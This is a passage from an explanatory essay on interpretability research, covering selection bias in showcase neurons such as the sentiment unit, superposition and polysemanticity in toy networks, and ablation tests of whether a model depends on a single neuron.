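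Even a small random sample can be useful. If someone judged five of 100 randomly chosen cells clear, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of clear cells would run from about 2 to 11 per cent. Judging 100 cells by eye is tedious, but it was possible in 2015. Deciding in advance what counts as clear is harder, because a judge who has seen a few good cells may start to see patterns in the poor ones.

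Another way to avoid choosing neurons is to measure every unit automatically. *Character Eyes* (2019) did this for networks that read words letter by letter and label their parts of speech. It combines the activation patterns of all of a model's hidden units into quantitative measures, and contrasts this approach with Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's inspection by hand. Researchers have since counted interpretable neurons in transformers on a much larger scale.

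### The best of 4,096 by luck

A large search can also turn up a neuron that only seems to track a concept. Suppose a network has 4,096 units, as many as the one Radford and colleagues studied, and that the units are independent of one another and of the concept. A researcher measures each unit's correlation with the concept on n texts. The measured correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 texts.

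If the researcher had named one unit in advance, its correlation would be stronger than 0.2, in either direction, only about 5 per cent of the time. But 5 per cent of 4,096 is about 205 units, and the researcher will look at the best of them. To find out how good the best typically is, we need the level that all 4,096 units stay below with a probability of one half. If each unit exceeds that level with probability p, then

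(1 − p)⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.00017

On a normal curve, this corresponds to about 3.76 standard deviations. With 100 texts, the best absolute correlation is therefore typically about 0.36, slightly less than 3.76 × 0.1 because correlations cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 texts, it is about 0.04.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same point in general terms in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They call it a weak hypothesis that if selective neurons matter, we should find some, and ask whether the baseline is the number expected by chance. They also suggest showing where any published example falls in the distribution it came from. For a neuron, this could be a histogram of all 4,096 correlations with an arrow marking the published one.

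Coloured passages are weaker tests than their length suggests. Suppose a passage has three quotations separated by ordinary text, six stretches in all. Many memory cells change slowly, so suppose also that each cell takes a high or a low value at random on each stretch. Two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns would look like a quotation detector, one high only inside quotations and the other high only outside them. In a layer of 512 cells, about 16 would match by luck, however many characters the passage contains. The printed passage alone therefore could not rule out that Karpathy's quotation cell was a coincidence, but Bau and colleagues later found a similar neuron in most of their translation networks, which is hard to put down to luck.

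Even when a neuron tracks a concept, its score in the search that found it will tend to be too high. Each measured score is a true score plus an error, and the neuron with the highest measured score probably had a positive error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

For example, suppose the units' true correlations with a concept are spread normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and measuring them on 100 texts adds errors of the same size. The best of 4,096 units will then typically score about 0.5. The expected true correlation of a unit is its measured score multiplied by

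τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true correlations and σ that of the errors. Both are 0.1 here, so on average half of the winning score is luck. With 10,000 texts, σ falls to 0.01 and 99 per cent of the winning score is real.

To correct for this selection effect, a researcher can choose the unit on one set of texts and report its score on a held-out set that played no part in the choice. The error on the second set is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, regardless of how many units were searched. This no longer works if the researcher responds to a disappointing score by choosing another unit, because the second set has then become part of the search.

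Chance cannot explain the sentiment unit's accuracy. The IMDB test set contains 25,000 film reviews, half of them positive. A unit unrelated to sentiment would get 50 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The best of 4,096 such units would reach about 51.2 per cent, or slightly more if its threshold were tuned on the same reviews. The sentiment unit scored above 92 per cent. Even if Radford and colleagues had chosen it using the test reviews, luck would account for only about one of the 42 points by which it beats guessing. The real units are also not independent, which makes the search effectively smaller.

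A neuron selected as the best of a large search is still evidence that such neurons exist, but it is not evidence that a typical neuron in the network is anything like it.

### Choices on top of choices

Researchers choose the model, layer, concept and passage as well as the unit, and these choices do not all bias the evidence in the same way.

A team that trains ten networks of 4,096 units and tries 100 concepts on each makes about 4 million comparisons. If none of the units tracked any of the concepts, the highest correlation would still be about 0.49 on 100 texts, compared with 0.36 for one network and one concept. With 10,000 texts, the highest of the 4 million would be only about 0.05. The highest correlation produced by chance rises slowly as the search grows and falls quickly as text is added, so a big search on a lot of labelled text is much less likely to mistake chance for a real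 match than a small search on a little text.

The best-known neurons came from models chosen for how well they predicted text, not for how clear their neurons were. Karpathy and colleagues used the best LSTM for each text, and Radford and colleagues compared smaller candidate models by how well they predicted reviews. Choosing a model this way doesn't make it more likely that a clear neuron will turn up by luck, but it limits the findings to models that predict well, which may have more or fewer clear neurons than others.

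The choice of layer can matter for a similar reason. Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in the upper layers of their three-layer networks were often almost fully open or fully closed, while those in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. This held across all their models, and they could not explain it. Storing information for a long time requires gates near those extremes, so an example from an upper layer may be a poor guide to the first layer. Bau and colleagues searched only the top layer of each encoder, so their results may not carry over to the layer below.

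The choice of concept is the hardest for outsiders to check. If a team looks for twenty concepts and finds neurons for three, it will naturally write about the three. A failed search for an irony neuron, for example, is unlikely to be written up, and without the failures nobody can work out how often a concept gets its own neuron. Studies that ranked neurons before naming them avoid this problem, but the top-ranked neurons are a biased sample too. Bau and colleagues could label 17 of the top 20 neurons in one ranking, but that 85 per cent rate may not hold for the other 480.

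The last choice is which passages to show. A unit that looks right on 60 per cent of passages would look right on all of six random ones only about 5 per cent of the time, but an author who chooses the passages can always find six. Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this, because the score can be accurate while the examples shown beside it make the unit look better than it is. Radford and colleagues made such a choice when they drew their examples from a pool of "high contrast" reviews. Leavitt and Morcos note that cherry-picking can be unintentional. They also warn that an extreme example may not resemble the ordinary ones, and borrow an illustration from image models. If a neuron responds to random visual noise, a program that constructs the ideal input for it may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that actually activate the neuron.

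### Cells that respond to one person

Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they recorded single cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that the recordings come from patients who have electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. In 2005 researchers reported cells that fired for different pictures of one famous person and even for the person's written name. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, describes how popular science took up the "Halle Berry neuron" and the "Jennifer Aniston cell". Science writers quickly linked them to grandmother cells, although Quian Quiroga, who led the recordings, did not believe they were grandmother cells as first conceived.

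The difficulty is that an experimenter can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, while the patient can recognise thousands of people and things. Suppose a cell responds to one in every 200 things that the patient knows. The probability that it responds to at least one of 100 pictures is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

and of the cells that do respond, 77 per cent will respond to exactly one. Most of the responsive cells would look as though they were devoted to a single person. But if the patient can recognise 10,000 things, each of these cells would respond to about 50 of them.

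Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated that a cell responds to roughly half a per cent of all things. They based this on how many pictures each recorded cell responded to, including the many cells that responded to none. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them. The true share could be lower, because cells that stay silent throughout a recording are easy to miss.

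The recordings stood and the famous cells remained highly selective, but the correction changed what was inferred from them. A cell that responds to one actress among 100 pictures fits a sparse code, in which each thing activates a small share of the cells and each cell helps represent many things. Some other recordings also suggest a sparse code. *A theory of the brain*, which defends single-unit coding, lists a cell that fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmarks, and one that fired to a spider and a snake but to no other animals. Each pair could still share one property, such as being a tall tower or a frightening animal.

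Later researchers could also avoid picking out individual neurons as examples. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients while they looked at 100 images, ten from each of ten categories. They analysed the pattern of activity across the whole population, and a classifier trained on these patterns could identify the category of images not used in its training.

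A list of the five inputs that most strongly activate a neuron can miss most of what it responds to, as can a recording session that shows a brain cell 100 pictures. But the missing base rate is easier to supply for language models than for brains, because anyone can record every unit in a network on any amount of text.

### What readers expected

A strong version of the charge against published neurons would be that they were unrepresentative and misled people, between 2015 and 2020, into expecting to understand a language model one neuron at a time. Leavitt and Morcos come closest to making it. They argue that pictures of single neurons can encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the network's task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They include Karpathy's and Radford's papers among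 the many single-neuron studies they have in mind, and point to the influence of such work as a sign of its appeal.

Leavitt and Morcos argue about how such pictures can affect readers, but they offer little evidence of actual effects. They quote no one who thought the quotation cell was typical. They cite experiments in which heatmaps marking the important parts of an input gave people little or no help in predicting a model's behaviour, but they describe no comparable experiment with pictures of neurons.

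Some statements from the period did raise expectations. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* brought to a wider public OpenAI's claim that other networks would also learn interpretable features. That doesn't imply that most of their units would be interpretable, and OpenAI did not say so. The nearest thing to an expectation that networks could be understood neuron by neuron comes from research on images. Leavitt and Morcos report that Olah and colleagues, in several articles between 2017 and 2020, proposed selective single units as building blocks for understanding networks. One of those articles, *Feature Visualization*, also helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons, so its readers had some warning.

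A long tradition expected the opposite. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the case for distributed representations in a 1986 chapter of that name. Smolensky argued in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units. Many researchers on recurrent networks held much the same view while the showcase neurons were appearing. Karpathy, on the page that made the neurons famous, called his network's state largely distributed. Ming and colleagues found that nearly every word changed almost every unit, and that a single unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. Bau and colleagues presented their work as contributing to an open debate between the two positions. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) warned that focusing on single interpretable units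 may mislead, and studied the whole hidden state instead.

Some popular coverage was careful too. *What one neuron knows*, a news item from the education company deeplearning.ai about a study of single units, described networks as more interpretable than people had realised, "but only up to a point", because not every unit encoded a familiar concept.

The evidence that showcase neurons produced a widespread false belief is therefore thin. Students and newcomers may well have formed the wrong impression without recording it, since people seldom write down what they take for granted. Among those who published, however, it is easier to find researchers who said that most units were hard to read than researchers who said the opposite. The literature lacked a measurement of the share of units that were readable. Karpathy's 5 per cent and Kementchedjhieva and Lopez's 16 per cent were both judgements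 by eye, and researchers deciding whether to study a network neuron by neuron had little else to go on.

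## The view that concepts are directions shared among many neurons

Karpathy's estimate left about 95 per cent of cells without an interpretation. Those cells may still carry information about recognisable concepts if each one represents only part of several concepts. On this view, a network represents a concept as a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions across the neurons of a layer. In a layer of two neurons, a concept might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). When the concept is present at strength 2, it adds 1.2 to the first neuron's activation and 1.6 to the second's. A concept with its own neuron is a special case, with the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1), and someone who interprets neurons one at a time will understand only concepts of this kind.

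The general idea of a distributed code was decades old by 2015. Researchers later added an account of why concepts in a network would share neurons, and when a concept would have its own neuron.

### Image units that mix unrelated things

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a version of the image classifier AlexNet. A common way to find out what an image neuron detects was to start from random pixels and adjust them until the neuron was highly active. This tends to produce a muddled picture if several kinds of image activate the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the images for each neuron into ten groups, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group, and started from those averages. For the "grocery store" output neuron, one starting point produced rows of fruit and another produced a shopfront.

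Nguyen and colleagues called such neurons multifaceted. A shopfront and a row of apples look different but belong to one concept, so the grocery neuron is not polysemantic. Some neurons in the middle of the network were harder to classify. The picture for one seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. They suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron, or that their method had failed to separate the groups. Two other visualisation techniques did not settle the question. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* nevertheless traces the idea of polysemanticity in machine learning to their paper, and notes that neuroscientists have a similar concept called mixed selectivity.

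*Feature Visualization* (2017) then gave a less ambiguous example, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and to the bodies of cars. It describes such neurons as "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggests that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) returned to this neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. They describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images they synthesised for it contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. That makes it less likely that the neuron detects a shared property nobody has named, as one could suspect of the underwater neuron. They had met such properties in other neurons, which looked mysterious until they recognised them as detectors of a boundary between fine and coarse detail.

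Olah and colleagues also found where some mixing takes place. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent neuron, and the network adds the car signal to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish dogs from cars as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

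The car circuit shows that the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so an inability to separate them did not force the mixing. The circuit does not show that the next layer was short of neurons.

The cat-and-car neuron is also a showcase neuron. Researchers chose it because its mixture is so clear. It proves that polysemantic neurons exist, but their base rate is as uncertain as it was for neurons like the quotation cell. Nguyen and colleagues likewise say they hand-picked their pictures of hidden neurons. After thousands of hours with InceptionV1's neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable.

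### Word senses as sums of directions

Work on word embeddings, which have no privileged basis, separately led to the idea that concepts are directions. In a famous early result, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), Sanjeev Arora, Yuanzhi Li and colleagues applied the idea to ambiguous words. They found that the vector for a word such as "tie" lies close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. They then looked for about 2,000 directions from which they could build the vector for every word in the vocabulary, using at most five directions per word. The embeddings had only 300 dimensions, so many of the directions had to overlap. Overlap does limited harm if each word uses only a few directions, a condition that also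 turned out to be crucial in networks.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues tested superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by building networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for a feature. Each feature has probability S, called the sparsity, of being absent, which gives it a value of 0. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The share of inputs in which a feature is present, p = 1 − S, is often easier to think about.

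The network compresses the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the loss

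L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

summed over features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

If we remove the ReLU, the network learns the m most important features, gives them perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. Representing one more would add interference, in which one feature's presence changes the value that the network reads for another. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference is always at least as great as the benefit of representing the extra feature, but with the ReLU the benefit can be greater.

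The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network gives the features weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is present, at 0.7, then h is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0. If only feature 2 is present, at 0.7, then h is −0.7 and the outputs are 0 and 0.7. In both cases the outputs match the inputs exactly. But if both features are present, at 0.7 and 0.5, then h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0, an error of 0.5 on each.

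Sharing the dimension gives a lower expected loss than reserving it for feature 1 whenever p is below 4/7. Both features are present with probability p², and if they share the dimension, each error then equals the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. With importances of 1, the expected loss from sharing is therefore p²/3. Reserving the dimension for feature 1 and always guessing the average for feature 2 gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 without, about nine times as large.

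If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because it degrades the important feature to represent a minor one. Elhage and colleagues compared the same options by calculation and in trained networks, and found that the best solution switches abruptly from one to the other as sparsity and importance change.

### Five features in two dimensions

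When a network has two dimensions to represent five features of different importance and is trained on dense data, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represents four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for non-neighbours. The table shows the output when only feature 1 is present, at full strength.

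| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with direction 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| With a bias of −0.31, after the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With directions 1.20 long and a bias of −0.45, after the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without lowering the true value. A negative bias pushes the small positive overlaps below zero, so the ReLU removes them too, but the bias also lowers the true value. Longer directions restore it. Making them 1.20 times as long multiplies every overlap by 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then leaves exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for its neighbours.

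This solution reproduces a feature perfectly only at full strength. At half strength, the output is 0.28 instead of 0.5, and at strengths below 0.31 it is zero. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks end up with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

The network can make a worse mistake when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, each cancels much of the other. With the settings in the last row of the table, the network outputs 0 for both and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent but lies between them.

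Whether such mistakes matter depends on how often they happen. If each feature is present in half of all inputs, 81 per cent of inputs contain two or more of the five. If each is present in a tenth, only 8 per cent do. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, because they rarely occur together. The toy networks also respond to correlations between features, tending to give perpendicular directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that exclude each other. On this account, the imaginary neuron described earlier, which responds to both chess notation and legal contracts, would be efficient because few texts contain both.

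Larger versions behaved similarly. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, the least important features entered superposition first and the most important last. The number of features that will fit is limited, however. A high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, but several features are usually active together and their small overlaps add up. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show that the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, m. The limit also scales roughly as 1/(p log(1/p)), where p is the probability that a feature is active, so it rises about 33-fold as p falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

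Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition was likely to occur in real models, but that the neat geometry might occur only in their toy networks.

### When a feature gets its own neuron

The networks described so far contain no neurons in the narrow sense. Rotating all the directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the axes of h have no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore put a second ReLU on the hidden layer:

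h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Now the hidden layer has a privileged basis, and W shows which features each neuron responds to. The network has five neurons for ten features, and each feature is three-quarters as important as the one before.

| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Neurons for one feature | Neurons for several features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | 5 | 0 |
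| 20 to 50 per cent | 3 | 2 |
| 15 per cent | 2 | 3 |
| 12 per cent | 1 | 4 |
| 8 per cent or less | 0 | 5 |

When each feature is present in 20 to 50 per cent of inputs, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the other two neurons. When each feature is present in 4 per cent of inputs or fewer, each one corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons can form exactly ten pairs, one for each feature.

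These networks were also selected, though for performance rather than readability. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 for each setting and displayed the one with the lowest loss. They say that typical solutions were often similar, but the table shows the best solutions that training found, which may differ from the usual ones.

Another weakness of this design is that the network only has to copy its input, a task that the hidden ReLU hinders. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious method uses two neurons for each feature. The network's 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but the researchers gave it 100 features.

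All its neurons were monosemantic when each feature was present in 30 per cent of inputs. At 3 per cent, a few neurons representing features of low importance had become highly polysemantic. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Like the imaginary chess neuron, they respond most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others. Elhage and colleagues point out that earlier work on language models had found the same pattern in real neurons.

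### Sentiment, quotations and other common features

The toy networks suggest that the features most likely to get their own neurons are those that occur often and cause large errors when misrepresented. Sentiment is a good candidate in a model of product reviews, because nearly every review expresses an opinion that affects which words come next. Quotation marks are similarly useful for predicting the text of a novel full of dialogue, and grammatical number for choosing between "greets" and "greet". By contrast, Elhage and colleagues presume that a person with a modest public profile appears in fewer than one in a million tokens. A network that knows about many such people could hardly give each one a neuron.

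The best-known showcase neurons are roughly the ones this theory would predict, and they are compatible with superposition in the rest of the network. But this explanation is an inference, because Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data and did not test their predictions on the LSTMs that Karpathy and Radford studied. Those LSTMs carry information from step to step and use tanh as well as gates, whereas the toy networks take one input at a time and use ReLU. In a comment published with the toy-model paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports that the boundary between sharing and not sharing moves considerably with the choice of activation function. The percentages in the table therefore cannot be carried over to an LSTM.

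The explanation is also rather easy to give after the fact, because nobody measured how important sentiment was to Radford's model independently of the sentiment unit. Elhage and colleagues list how to estimate importance and sparsity in real models as an open question. A fairer test would train the same LSTM on mixtures of text with fewer and fewer reviews. If the theory is right, the sentiment unit should gradually take on other meanings, or sentiment should spread over more units.

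If the network used superposition, Radford and colleagues' decision to train it on reviews may have caused it to develop a sentiment unit, as well as making that unit easier to find.

The theory suggests a further bias in searches that start from a concept. The concepts that come to mind easily, such as tense, sentiment or the months of the year, tend to be common and useful. If common and useful features are the most likely to get their own neurons, the success rate of these searches will overstate the share of all features that have their own neuron.

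### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, because features may lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, A and B. One neuron holds 0.71A + 0.71B and the other holds 0.71A − 0.71B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but their sum recovers A and their difference recovers B, up to a constant factor. The features therefore do not interfere, and the layer has enough neurons for both. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, as they did in the toy networks when the features were dense. A real network with enough neurons for its features should therefore not mix them without some other reason.

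Lecomte and colleagues (2023) give such a reason, which they call incidental polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that random starting weights can place several features close to the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity can then preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues also observed this in trained models.

Spare neurons would not prevent such accidents, as a rough calculation shows. If each of 100 features starts closest to a random one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting closest to the same neuron. We should therefore expect about five collisions, even though the layer has ten times as many neurons as features.

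InceptionV1 could have put cars on dog neurons because it had too few neurons or because its starting weights happened to favour those neurons, and the car circuit is consistent with both explanations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines superposition as a layer having features whose directions are not perpendicular but which a specified method of reading the layer can still recover. Elhage and colleagues use the word for a stronger claim, that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Recovering more features than dimensions would establish this. A list of labelled neurons shows neither the angles between the features' directions nor the number of recoverable features, however many of the labels are mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues later reported evidence of superposition in real language models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find the overlapping directions.

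Some apparent mixtures may also be single features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity in language models overlook whether the inputs share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may simply detect the word, not two separate meanings. The same problem could affect an example in the toy-model paper, where Elhage and colleagues expect the early neurons of a transformer to be highly polysemantic because they have to distinguish uses of the same token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A neuron active for all four might be a mixture of four rare features or a detector of one common token.

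The amount of polysemanticity also depends on how one measures it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) lists the 30 per cent of GPT-2 neurons with the highest activations for each class in a dataset, and counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is on more than one list. For positive and negative film reviews, the lists overlap by more than 60 per cent, whereas two random lists of that length would overlap by 30 per cent. But both kinds of review discuss actors and plots, so a perfectly monosemantic neuron for films would appear on both lists. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have unrelated meanings.

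### Whether every feature is a direction

A more radical objection is that networks may not work entirely with discrete features. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made this objection in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He distinguishes a weak claim, that networks represent many interesting things as directions, from a strong one, that all of a network's computation consists of operations on such directions. He considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. Examples of readable directions do little to confirm the strong claim, just as a few clear neurons do little to confirm a claim about most neurons.

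Researchers often also assume that each direction has one simple meaning. Smith doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts for the directions to match. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds. A network that handles three colours and three shapes could use six directions, one for each colour and each shape. Someone who looks for more than six may find nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, all easy to label. The list of nine would be a worse description because it hides that the network treats colour and shape separately.

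Some directions might also have a clear function without corresponding to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might contain something similar, which would be hard to recognise from a list of top-activating examples. Smith saw a milder version of this problem in sparse autoencoder features from small Pythia models. When he studied their role in how the model handled relative clauses, several seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural, but their strongest examples over a whole dataset suggested something more specific.

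His deeper argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may rank one move above another because of the outcome of a long search, and no single variable has to contain the reason. If every ability required an explicit representation, the ability to use that representation would require another, and so on, so at some point there has to be machinery that works without one.

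Labels such as "Arabic feature" and "quotation cell" therefore do not explain how a network recognises Arabic or quotations. Lakretz and colleagues went further in their study of grammatical number by explaining which gates store the number and which unit controls them.

Defenders of the directions view can reply that they do not need the strong claim, because superposition can explain why many neurons are hard to interpret even if a network also does things that no set of directions captures. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about what their toy networks implied for real ones. They offered three possible definitions of a feature without committing to any, but preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Smith objects that this definition assumes that such properties exist.

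The strong claim is also difficult to test. A reader of Smith's post observed that existing methods cannot distinguish a network without discrete features from one whose features people cannot understand. Smith replied that a structure would count against the strong claim if it had a clear function but did not break down into separate directions, and he pointed to work on features that need more than one dimension. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He also reported that researchers had largely moved away from it and now valued sparse autoencoders more as tools for exploration than as a way to find a network's true variables.

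## Whether the selected neuron does the model's work

Being able to read a concept from a neuron does not show whether the model uses that neuron or depends on it. The model uses the neuron if changing the neuron's value changes the output in a way that fits the concept. It depends on the neuron if the output gets worse without it because nothing else in the network supplies the same information.

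A neuron can encode a feature without the model needing it, or even using it. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, both encode the sentiment of a review exactly, as +1 or −1, and that the output layer computes the model's preference for words of praise as ua + vb. If u = 1 and v = 0, setting a to zero removes the preference. If u and v are both ½, setting a to zero halves the preference but leaves its sign correct, so the model uses a but doesn't need it to favour the right kind of word. If u = 0 and v = 1, setting a to zero changes nothing. A classifier trained on either neuron alone would be perfect in all three networks, so we can't tell from its accuracy which network we have.

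### Deleting the sentiment unit from a classifier

Radford compared one unit with all 4,096, which did not show whether the other 4,095 held the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Using the original network's weights, they recorded its final state for each review, removed the sentiment unit's value, and trained a new logistic regression on the remaining values. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier got right. SST and MR contain short texts from film reviews, CR contains customer reviews of products, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews.

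| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowers accuracy by about half a point on three datasets and not at all on SST. The other units therefore hold nearly all the information about sentiment that a classifier can extract. The single unit also looks less complete here than in the original paper, because Radford and colleagues compared it with the full set of units on IMDB, where it comes closest to matching them. On SST, a classifier that reads only this unit makes 39 per cent more errors than one that reads all the units.

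Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 units drawn at random. The accuracies were roughly normally distributed, with the sentiment unit's 88.52 per cent in the lower tail, so most of the random sets outperformed it. Each set had only a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all the better sets lacked it.

A unit that nearly matches 100 others combined is still exceptional, because many weak signals can together be accurate. If 100 units were each right only 55 per cent of the time, a classifier that averaged their values could be right about 90 per cent of the time, provided that their errors were independent and normally distributed. However, Donnelly and Roegiest also found a few other single units that rivalled this one. The comparison with 100 units does count against the claim that almost all of the network's information about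 sentiment is in one unit.

Some of their other conclusions rest on very small differences. They suggest that the sentiment unit hinders classification on SST because deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points, or about two sentences in a test set of roughly 2,000. They also deleted each unit in turn and found one whose removal raised accuracy to 92.15 per cent, a gain of about eight sentences. But this was the best of 4,096 deletions, so some gain of that kind is likely by luck. When they deleted several of these apparently harmful units together, accuracy hardly improved, as expected if the individual gains were mostly noise. Their own explanation is that the full classifier had already learned to work around the harmful units.

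They trained the network again and also found a strongly predictive sentiment unit, with its sign reversed, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. This strengthens the case for the unit in one respect, since it is unlikely to be an accident of one network's starting weights.

### One word at the end of a review

Donnelly and Roegiest also added one word, "Wonderful" or "Terrible", to the end of every test review. With all 4,096 units available, accuracy on SST fell from 91.76 per cent to 52.17 with "Wonderful" and to 72.16 with "Terrible". On CR, "Terrible" did more harm, cutting accuracy from 91.38 per cent to 48.01. A classifier would score near 50 per cent if it called almost every review positive, or almost every one negative.

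IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and one extra word lowered accuracy on them by less than two points. Ten extra words lowered it to 50.30 per cent for the positive word and 53.17 per cent for the negative one. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text scored about 89 per cent on SST with either word added, slightly above its 88.03 per cent on the unaltered reviews. It also gave large weights to more units, so how concentrated sentiment appears to be depends partly on whether the classifier uses the units' values at the end of a text or their averages over all of it.

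These tests used all the units, so they show a weakness in the network's final state, not specifically in the sentiment unit. It is a weakness only if the goal is to judge the whole review. The network's task was to predict the next byte, and a complaint is more likely to follow "Terrible". Radford and colleagues described their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which should respond strongly to the latest word.

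### What a retrained classifier cannot show

Donnelly and Roegiest let the intact network finish reading, then deleted the sentiment unit from a record of the network's activity. The unit had fed into the gates of the other units at every step, so some of the sentiment information in those units at the end of the review may have come from it.

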